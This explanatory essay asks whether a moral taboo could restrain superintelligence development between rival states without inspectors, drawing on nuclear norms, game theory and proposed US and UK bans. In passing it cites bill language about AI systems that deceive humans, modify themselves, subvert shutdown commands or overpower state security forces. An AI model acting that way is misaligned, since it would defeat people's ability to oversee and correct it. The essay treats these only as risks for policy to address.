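# Could a taboo restrain frontier AI or superintelligence development without inspection?

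## What a taboo is and how it can restrain without inspectors

Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though laws and proposals define it differently. Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and some legislators have called on governments to prohibit its development, and some want that work to be seen as morally disgraceful, as chemical weapons and human cloning are. In the simplest case, two rival states have both pledged not to develop superintelligence. Each has the money and engineers to build it anyway, and neither admits inspectors. Why might either keep its word?

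The case is hypothetical. Donald Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026 that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's own record of the meeting adds little detail. Still, the case isolates the question of what would hold either side back without inspectors.

### Norms, taboos and stigma

A norm is a shared expectation about how states, companies or people should behave. In *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, the political scientist Finnemore (2017) points out that nobody can create a norm just by announcing it. The United States spoke out against commercial cyber espionage, but a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. People can follow a norm without liking it. Finnemore observes that most people would not choose to wear a necktie, but they put one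 on when the occasion requires it. Governments likewise follow rules they resent to keep their standing in a group.

A taboo is an especially strong norm, one that makes breaking a prohibition seem shameful or unthinkable, not just harmful to one's interests. The best-known account comes from the study of nuclear weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) defines a taboo as "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition" concerned with protecting individuals and societies from behaviour they see as dangerous. The nuclear taboo has some features that outsiders can observe: a prohibition that refers to a danger, an expectation of awful or uncertain consequences if anyone breaks it, and a "bright line" between non-use and use, so that a state which crosses it is immediately in a very different situation. The taboo also depends on what people believe. Political and military leaders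 were already using the word "taboo" in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use, and Tannenwald argues that believing in the taboo helped to make it real.

On this definition, a taboo is a belief about a behaviour, so abstaining from the behaviour is little evidence of a taboo. For example, a state that does not develop superintelligence because it cannot afford the chips is not observing a taboo.

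Stigmatization is the deliberate effort to make an activity and the people who take part in it disreputable. According to Tannenwald, the first step is to put the activity in a separate category from things it resembles, as the United Nations did in 1948 when it defined "weapons of mass destruction". Campaigners against superintelligence likewise have to separate it from the AI products that people already use and like. After that, restraint that continues for years, for whatever reasons, can become a convention that people feel obliged to follow.

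### What remains when there are no inspectors

Verification covers all the ways of judging whether a party complies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for anything that gives one party justified confidence in another, including measures that prevent violations. Inspection is the part of verification in which outsiders enter sites, or examine records and equipment, under an agreement that admits them. For example, an official who counts fuel rods inside a declared reactor is inspecting it, while an analyst in another country who studies a satellite photograph of the reactor is verifying without inspection.

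The analyst's work is part of national intelligence, which is what a state can learn about others without their consent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists the main sources used in the history of nuclear arms control: satellites and radar, spies, whistleblowers and indiscreet accomplices, the monitoring of suspicious purchases, intercepted communications, and published material. Treaties call the technical sources "national technical means". The first American and Soviet arms treaties relied largely on satellite images, and on-site inspections came later. States can also agree not to interfere with each other's monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) borrows language for this from the treaty that limited anti-missile defences.

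Without inspection, the two rivals in the example would still gather information by watching each other as closely as they could. But they would lack the means to settle a doubt, and often the means to convince anyone else. Satellite images can be ambiguous, as Baker notes, and a document that an intelligence agency hands over might be a forgery. Baker and colleagues say one drawback of national intelligence is that third parties find it hard to check, so a government could be nearly certain that its rival was cheating and still fail to persuade its own allies.

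### How a frontier model is made

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems that exist or are being built at a given time. How developers build these systems determines what a spy could notice or an engineer could refuse to do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of building an AI model. Developers first gather and clean an immense collection of text, images and other data. During pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while the training software adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not much use without further training. Developers then refine it in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and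 penalises undesirable ones. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Post-training has traditionally needed less computing and more human labour than pre-training, but a growing share of recent improvement has come from it and from letting finished models compute for longer before they answer.

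The effort is usually measured in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written as a power of ten (10^26 is a one followed by twenty-six zeros). The chips that perform these operations sit in data centres and use a lot of electricity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

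The remaining ingredients are people and algorithms, the methods developers use to design and train a model. Scher estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the frontier. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so Scher argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as hardware. But research is much harder to see than hardware. Chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and researchers can test many ideas on a few chips, although they need far more to confirm that an idea still works at full scale.

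### Use norms and development norms

A use norm forbids employing a thing. A development norm forbids making it at all. Nuclear weapons supply an example of each. The taboo that Tannenwald describes is a use norm: it stands against the first use of nuclear weapons and does not entirely rule out owning them or preparing to fire them. In a later book, Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, remarks on how odd the combination was, with arsenals growing towards a peak of nearly 70,000 weapons in the 1980s while their use became less and less acceptable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a development norm, because the states that joined without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. (They also accepted inspectors.)

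Campaigners want a norm against developing superintelligence. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence".

This makes the problem harder than the nuclear comparison suggests. Anyone can tell without an inspector that no state has dropped a nuclear bomb on an enemy since 1945. Each year of non-use added to that public record, so the taboo could harden through repetition, as Tannenwald describes. If two states abstained from building superintelligence, each would have to take the other's record of restraint partly on trust.

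### Four ways a taboo could hold

People may come to find the prohibited act so unthinkable that nobody in either government proposes a secret project, or anyone who does fails to win support. Something similar happened in Sweden and Switzerland, which once assumed that they would acquire nuclear weapons as simply the latest military technology. Tannenwald reports that no one there now thinks this way. This kind of restraint doesn't depend on fear of getting caught, so it works even if no one can see violations. However, it is seldom absolute. Tannenwald claims that norms "shape realms of possibility", making some courses of action less likely. Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, doubt that a taboo is anything more than prudence.

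Aversion to a weapon can also be weaker than talk of a taboo suggests. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino report a survey experiment in which Americans showed only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few signs of a taboo. Their attitudes depended largely on whether the weapon would be militarily useful. The subjects were members of the public, and the officials who would make the decision may be more inhibited. Still, a long period of abstention does not by itself show deep conviction. In the two-state case, even a deep conviction can restrain the government that holds it without reassuring the other government, which cannot see it.

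Exposure may cost a state its reputation. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, sets out a rule from the legal scholar Andrew Guzman: a state complies if the reputational gain from complying exceeds whatever else it would get by breaking its commitment. That comparison is only straightforward when others will learn of a breach. If they might not, the state has to discount the reputational loss by the chance of discovery, and it complies when

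p × R > B

where p is the probability that a violation comes to light, R the loss of reputation if it does, and B the benefit of violating. If R is worth 10 and discovery has a one-in-five chance, then any benefit above 2 is enough to tempt a state that cares about nothing else. A taboo works on R, since a shameful breach costs more standing than a technical one. It does nothing directly about p, and when p is zero the size of R is irrelevant. So reputation needs violations to be visible to somebody, though a defector with a bag of documents would do as well as an inspector.

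Guzman doesn't expect reputation to restrain states when important security interests are at stake, and he expects it to have little effect on pariah states, which have no good name left to lose. Thompson thinks sanctions by other states can make up some of the difference, but the state that punishes a violator bears the burden, while every state that wanted the rule kept benefits. In Thompson's model, a state will punish a violator, even against opposition, if the violation harms it more than imposing sanctions would, counting both the material expense and the political damage of acting without support. Support is harder to win when the violator's conduct is ambiguous, as it is likely to be when the evidence consists of satellite pictures and anonymous sources.

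Domestic law and professional refusal may deprive developers of what they need to build frontier AI. Governments often write norms into law, which, in Finnemore's account, puts the state's coercive power behind them. Researchers, investors and chip suppliers then have reasons to stay away that are unrelated to foreign policy. Scher estimates that total research effort would fall to around 1–10% of its earlier level if a treaty made frontier research a crime and the work became seriously stigmatized. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. The estimate also assumes a treaty with verification, so it doesn't predict what a taboo alone would achieve.

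Domestic law and individual refusal can both work without a rival state seeing anything. The law relies on police and prosecutors to find offenders, and they have search powers that no foreign inspector is likely to get. Refusal does not even require detection, because an engineer who turns down a job weakens the project whether or not anyone hears about it. That engineer also now knows that the project exists, which is one way secrets get out. But a government can exempt itself. Laws that would close a private company may not apply to a defence ministry laboratory, and Finnemore's example of human rights treaties that governments sign and then decline to carry out is not encouraging. In such a laboratory, refusal is the main remaining restraint, and it weakens as AI systems take over more of the research, because a government can copy software instead of recruiting people.

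Finally, each side may hold back because the other does. This is reciprocity, and it depends on information more than anything else on the list does. Baker and colleagues observe that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since holding back alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Suppose that a state values mutual restraint at 4, a race in which both build at 1, and holding back alone while its rival builds at 0. If building alone is worth 5, the state does better by building whatever its rival does, so trusting its rival would not change its decision. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that its leaders come to see building alone as disgraceful, or as dangerous to themselves, and value it at only 3. The state then does best to hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is better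 than even. This is an assurance game, in which both sides want restraint but either may abandon it out of fear. Baker assumes that without effective monitoring, states will face either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game with low trust.

A taboo could support reciprocity by changing what leaders want, and could also raise trust if each side has reason to think that the other's officials and scientists would balk at the work. But reciprocity works only if each government stays reasonably confident, year after year, that the other is complying, whereas concern for reputation can restrain a government if there is just a fair chance that a violation will come out. A satellite photograph that shows no sign of a secret project supports that confidence only to the extent that such a project would have been visible.

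## What the calls for prohibition ask for

Two rival states can watch each other for breaches of a promise only if both know what they promised. Since October 2025, campaigners and legislators have put forward three main texts that would prohibit superintelligence, none of which is in force: a short public statement, a bill in the United States Congress and a bill in the British Parliament.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

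The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In a single sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. The preamble says that many leading AI companies aim to build, within the coming decade, systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses a slightly lower threshold, defining superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans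 at most cognitive tasks.

The signatories are an unusually mixed group. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported over 50,000 signatures shortly after the launch. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. But signing commits nobody to anything, so a researcher who signs can still take a job at a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

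Supporters also differ on how strong a prohibition they want. The AI researcher Stuart Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical signatories, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary as well as dangerous. Moore's view could support a full taboo, while Russell's is closer to drug regulation, which lets a company sell a new drug once it has shown the drug is safe. The two conditions fit Russell's reading better, because people who accept them consider superintelligence premature, and it is hard to make anyone ashamed of work that might be legal in a few years. The work could still carry a stigma in the meantime, just as testing a drug on people without approval is disgraceful even though testing it with approval is routine.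 But someone would have to give that approval, and the text leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough.

The 2025 statement also contains nothing about verification or enforcement. The Future of Life Institute had asked for more in 2023, when its open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) reprints the letter's wording, which said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and others objected in 2025 that the new statement didn't explain how a moratorium would work, and that one would be difficult to carry out. The Center for AI Safety reports that the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus motivates people to develop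 the details.

There is some evidence for Alexander's side. The institute said it wanted to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that each of them knows the others object too. Within five months, Senator Bernie Sanders was citing their demand to support a bill that would stop the construction of new AI data centres. His next bill, unlike that one, would prohibit superintelligence itself.

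### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the new bill on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they unveiled the full bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

The Sanders ban would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the sponsors define superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

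Three weeks earlier, the sponsors had set a lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary for the September announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The word "match" extends the definition to AI that equals human reasoning, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The earlier wording might therefore have outlawed a model already on the market.

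Reports conflict on how the proposal would treat AI systems that can modify their own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan, who cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A developer could presumably keep working on a system that showed a warning sign, at least for a while, but not on one the law banned.

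Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would impose a temporary pause on a much wider class of systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that wanted to build or sell such systems would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could estimate the number of operations from a company's plans before training began, which makes the pause easier to police than the ban.

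Anyone who violated or tried to get around either one could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar note that the prison term is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison stigmatizes one kind of AI research in a small way, by grouping it with bomb-making instead of commercial software.

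The sponsors also present the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they cite pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their technology outran their safeguards, and say that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back these up. If they are right, the leading developers announced a norm of restraint and then raced each other anyway. Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

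The sponsors would make it national policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the new department would work on these with the State Department. They also mention export controls and coordination with allies. Export controls can slow a rival without its consent, so they do not require it to admit inspectors. The sponsors' summary does not mention inspection in other countries, but on the day of the launch Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

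The summary also does not mention secret government work. The ban applies to any "person or entity", with no reference to the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

The bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Fortune reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

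### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's full draft, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not refer to human intelligence. A system that outperformed people at most office work but could not evade the authorities would be superintelligence under the American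 bill but not under the British one. A narrow hacking system that could paralyse the British state and do little else would probably be superintelligence only under the British bill.

The drafters want to stop development well before that point, so they also regulate what they call precursors, which include resources. The Home Secretary would have to list computing capacity as one of these resources. Cloud companies and other suppliers that the Home Secretary designates would keep a register of their customers, recording how much computing each one gets and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

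The draft also counts certain AI skills as precursors: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering their training data. The draft's list of research goals that would bring superintelligence much closer currently has one entry, automating AI research. Intentionally pursuing it would be a crime.

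The main offence is to work intentionally towards superintelligence, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing it. If a company trained a model to write better software and the model also became much better at breaking into networks on its own, a court would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would then have to show that the company had failed to give the risk due consideration, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. Someone charged with intentional development could not argue in their defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or that it followed the industry's own safety codes.

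Automating AI research and developing superintelligence both carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A court could fine an organisation £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, that is £1 billion, and the court could add a daily fine of up to about £1.4 million if the offence continued. The court would also have to order the models, data and hardware involved to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

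The draft law relies heavily on inspection for enforcement inside Britain. The Home Secretary could send inspectors on "challenge inspections", a term from arms control, to companies with monitoring duties under the law or to anyone reasonably suspected of an offence. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and make a company hand over an AI system for tests, which they could forbid the company to observe. The draft also provides for anonymous reporting channels, immunity for whistleblowers who act in good faith, and criminal penalties for retaliating against them. These protections make a violation more likely to be discovered even where no inspector has visited.

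Unlike the American sponsors' summary, the British draft covers the government's own conduct. Its prohibitions expressly bind the Crown, which in British law includes ministries and the armed forces. But the part that creates inspections and penalties has no such clause, and British statutes generally bind the Crown only expressly or by necessary implication. It is therefore doubtful that an inspector could force entry to a defence laboratory, and any inspector who did would work for the same government as the laboratory.

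The ban also would not apply to work carried out wholly outside Britain. The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least once every six months. Under the draft, the agreement should include "verification, inspection and enforcement arrangements" good enough to give reasonable assurance that the parties are complying, as well as measures to induce other states to join. In the meantime, the government would prepare and rehearse plans in case someone, at home or abroad, develops superintelligence anyway. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Sobel wants AI safety to be part of its programme.

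The bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely pass because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government has declined to back this one (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### What another state could check

Both groups of legislators would use police, courts and prison rather than rely on stigma alone, and the British drafters also want international inspection. Both bans would take effect without waiting for a treaty. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill, officials in Beijing could read the statute, follow any trials and see whether American companies dropped their projects. That would be better evidence of restraint than a pledge, because a government gives up more by jailing its own engineers than by making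 a promise. The officials would still have no right to enter an American data centre, and any American inspectors would answer to the government whose secret projects worried Beijing. Until the two countries reached an agreement, they would have to judge each other's restraint without inspection.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would avoid this interval by having states accept the prohibition and the checks together.

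| Text | Kind | Whom it would bind | Enforcement | Must other states accept checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Norm only | Nobody | None | Not addressed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US, 2026) | Domestic law, not passed | People and companies under US law | New federal department, up to 20 years in prison, "corporate death penalty" | Not for the domestic ban; depends on later agreements |
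| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK, 2026) | Domestic law, not passed | People, companies and the Crown, for work in the UK | Domestic inspectors, up to life in prison, fines, forfeiture | Not for the domestic ban; yes under the treaty that ministers would have to seek |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft (2025) | Treaty, not adopted | States that join | Verification among the parties | Yes |

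## The case that stigma can restrain development before inspection exists

A treaty with inspectors would probably take years to negotiate, and the companies that want superintelligence hope to build it within a decade. Some campaigners therefore want to start with moral condemnation, which needs no treaty. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has argued since 2023 that a strong enough backlash could hold AI back for decades. Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre also want a prohibition, but they rely less on public feeling. They want it to lead to laws and limits on computing, and they expect someone to check that these are followed.

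### Cutting off what developers need

How soon AI matches human abilities depends on how hard the problem is and on how much talent, money and hardware people put into it. Miller thinks forecasters argue about the difficulty but assume the resources will keep growing. He thinks public anger could cut off those resources.

Public anger at AI would probably start with everyday harms. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lost their jobs to AI would be educated and politically active, and they would have time to organise. Sexual uses of AI would offend both conservatives and feminists, and AI-assisted violence would horrify almost everyone. Fiction since *Frankenstein* has made people wary of artificial minds, so campaigners would only have to connect that fear to actual companies.

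Miller expects AI researchers to feel the stigma first. He expects the public to see their career as evil and them as tainted, and their parents, spouses and friends to turn against them. Most could leave for well-paid jobs in cybersecurity or computer games. Miller thinks they would give way quickly because they are used to admiration, whereas decades of hostility have made behaviour geneticists stubborn.

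Investors would come under similar pressure. Many already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling. Miller expects disgust to spread by association, so that a small AI division could taint a company the size of Microsoft or Google. If enough shareholders sold their shares, the company would have to close or sell the division to stop its share price from falling.

A developer also needs chips, cloud computing, offices, lawyers and a bank. Some firms refuse to deal with cannabis shops or pornographers, and Miller thinks they could refuse AI developers too. A landlord can turn down an AI company without inspecting anything, because the company says openly what it is trying to build. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns against superintelligence, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people in the industry brag about the work at parties and that it "is not a secret operation", according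 to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Leahy called official acknowledgement of the risks a first step towards stigmatizing and perhaps outlawing such work. If the stigma took hold, the bragging would presumably stop, and landlords and banks would know less about their customers.

### Why law might need condemnation

Developers also depend on public tolerance, since voters and officials decide what is legal. Miller (2025) says in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working…* that regulations and treaties seldom work well unless people also condemn what they forbid. Laws depend on police and soldiers to use force against people with strong reasons to disobey, and Miller thinks they won't do so unless they believe the rule is righteous. He cites chemical weapons and human cloning as cases where moral revulsion made a ban easier to pass. Conversely, many U.S. states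 stopped prohibiting cannabis as disapproval of it faded.

This is too strong as a claim about police, since officers enforce tax and customs rules every day without moral fervour. It is more plausible for legislators and prosecutors, who choose which laws to pass and which offences to pursue, and who would face heavy lobbying from a rich industry.

Miller (2025), in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, called for a global campaign to stigmatize and ostracize anyone who tries to build superintelligence. He does not object to all AI, and he advises a matchmaking company that uses AI designed only for that purpose. He wants campaigners to condemn individuals because people pass moral judgement on other people more readily than on market forces. He thinks that if campaigners say an industry is risking the lives of everyone's children but won't condemn anyone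 who works in it, listeners will conclude that the campaigners don't mean it.

### Miotti and Aguirre on prohibition now

Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, appeals to national interest more than to disgust. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a superintelligent system, because the system would pursue its own objectives rather than serve as its owner's weapon and could overpower any government's security forces. A June 2026 guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, applies the same reasoning to Britain and urges it to prohibit superintelligence at home, then gather a coalition of states to prohibit it globally.

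Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, and the largest data centres use as much power as a small city. Miotti says this makes a ban enforceable for now. But better algorithms and more efficient hardware could reduce the resources needed until nobody can monitor them, possibly within a few years. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) therefore urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". That timing is a problem for Miller's account, in which visible harm sets off the backlash. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti discussed tobacco regulation as a comparison, but the stigma against tobacco took decades to build.

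Miotti combines stigma with a proposed agreement that would follow the rule "trust but verify". Its members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried to build superintelligence.

Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, points out in *Keep the Future Human* that societies already refuse to do some things they could do, such as eugenics and the bioengineering of humans. The essay would draw a new line at systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable humans. Software that lacks one of the three could still be extremely useful, and Aguirre wants more of it. This line would let campaigners condemn superintelligence without condemning a program that finds new drugs.

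Aguirre also argues that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it. Companies and states are racing because each believes that intelligence is power and that it would be the one to hold it. A government that accepted Aguirre's argument would have little reason to start a secret project, even without inspection.

Aguirre thinks the political and social will to take control of AI development is missing, and that if it emerges in time, it will come from widespread understanding of what companies are building. Governments would then cap the computing used to train and run AI, partly through security features in the chips. After world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *Statement* but asked for practical solutions. So of the three, only Miller presents condemnation as the main restraint.

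### Staffing a secret project

Suppose a government decides to build superintelligence in secret after the work has become disgraceful. It has to approach engineers, and any who refuse could report it. Those who accept have to hide the work from their families for years, and some will have second thoughts because their society has taught them to find it shameful.

Miller thinks that if AGI development were stigmatized, people would watch for AGI projects among their friends, relatives and colleagues and report them to the authorities, as they would report human traffickers. He considers AI researchers unlikely to use violence to silence an informer. He also wants to let insiders redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their employers and joining the campaign.

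The size of the staff matters a great deal. If each of n people has the same probability r of reporting the project in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If each of 1,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing the project, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If shame raised each person's chance to one in 200, it would be over 99%. A taboo could therefore make discovery more likely as well as more damaging to a government's reputation. But with only 100 people and a one-in-1,000 chance for each, the figure falls to about 10%, so automating the research would help a government keep the secret. The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently, which real employees don't. A security service picks people for their loyalty and can keep most of them from knowing what the whole project is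 for.

Refusal also undermines reporting, because the engineers with the strongest objections are the most likely to inform. If they all turn the job down, the project is left with people who feel no shame. Miller's example of behaviour genetics suggests this, since he says decades of stigma have left that field to the thick-skinned. The best informers might be people who joined for some other purpose and learned later what they were working on.

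An insider who talks can do part of an inspector's job by revealing that a violation exists and perhaps where. But silence from insiders proves little, because a rival government that hears nothing can't tell whether there is no project or whether one exists and nobody has leaked it.

### Whether rival states would share the stigma

If only one country comes to see the work as shameful, its developers may stop while those in a rival country continue. In 2023 Miller answered that the United States was the only significant actor and that its companies should stop driving the race. That answer is out of date, since by September 2026 Ro Khanna was calling for an agreement with China.

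In the conference talk, Miller argued instead that the two countries are racing towards disaster rather than a weapon. Xi Jinping might come to see that a Chinese superintelligence would take all power from the Communist Party. Miller argued that no major government would be tempted to cheat once they all understood that building superintelligence in secret would be suicide.

If every leader believed this, inspection would hardly matter. But a leader can take the danger seriously and still be tempted to build. In the earlier example of two rival states, mutual restraint was worth 4 and building alone was worth 5. If extinction counts as 0, the same as losing the race, and the rival is holding back, a leader does better to build when the chance of extinction is below 20%. If extinction counts as −20, the threshold falls to 4%. Miller puts the risk well above 50%, so restraint is clearly better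 by his estimate, but a head of government who trusted the country's own engineers might put it at 1%, below both thresholds.

This argument also depends more on fear than on shame. A government that holds back only because it expects to be destroyed will reconsider as soon as its scientists say they have made the system safe, whereas under a taboo it would still hesitate.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes changing the incentives directly by having states publicly agree that anyone who breaks a ban should lose more than they gained. Manheim says this would reinforce other agreements without an additional mechanism, and would also give a future superintelligence guidance on how to remedy the wrong of creating it. But Manheim concedes that the plausible advantage from defecting is tremendous. The other states would have to discover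 the breach while they were still strong enough to punish it, or else depend on the superintelligence to impose the penalty.

### Whether it would survive useful AI

One objection to Miller is that AI is too valuable to stigmatize. Companies profit from each improvement, the same kinds of chips run video games, and few people find chatbots disgusting. Miller replies that the immense benefits of AGI are speculative, and that intelligence research and behaviour genetics also promised great benefits before critics stigmatized them. The comparison is weak because those fields offered mostly promises, while AI developers already have customers. It is also hard to separate superintelligence from products that people like when the same company makes both.

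Opponents of AI may also condemn it too early. On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter called Knight replied to Miller that calling people evil starts a "moral duel", in which bystanders must decide which side is the villain. A movement with 90% support may win, but one with 1% will probably lose, as militant vegans do when they call meat-eaters murderers. Another commenter pointed out that most people eat meat but very few build superintelligence, so calling its developers evil does not accuse the public. The public becomes more implicated, though, as more people depend on AI at work.

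Miller answered Knight that polls already show that most people worry about AI, and that these people only need to learn that they are the majority. There is also some sign of moral feeling, since the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello has found that attitudes to AI are turning from preferences into judgements of good and evil. Knight conceded that Miller's historical examples, including the campaigns against slavery and landmines, made the idea more plausible, but still opposed stigmatizing developers. A commenter called Richard doubted that there was a consensus to build on, citing the AI scientist Yann LeCun and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as prominent people who do not treat superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

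Condemnation could also split along party lines. A commenter called Kaj responded to the conference talk by warning that if conservatives attack AI as a liberal project, liberals may start to support it. Miller said he wanted to give each group reasons drawn from its own values, such as the dignity of work for conservatives and economic inequality for liberals. But the talk described the developers as conservatives' political enemies, which invites the reaction Kaj feared.

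### Whether it would reach the people doing the work

Two employees of AI companies joined the argument on LessWrong, and neither was ashamed. One of them, Boaz Barak, works at OpenAI on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He doubted that the tactic would work and said that the Nazi comparisons in the thread made talking with such critics less appealing. Miller replied that risking human extinction was the radical position and that opposing it was common sense.

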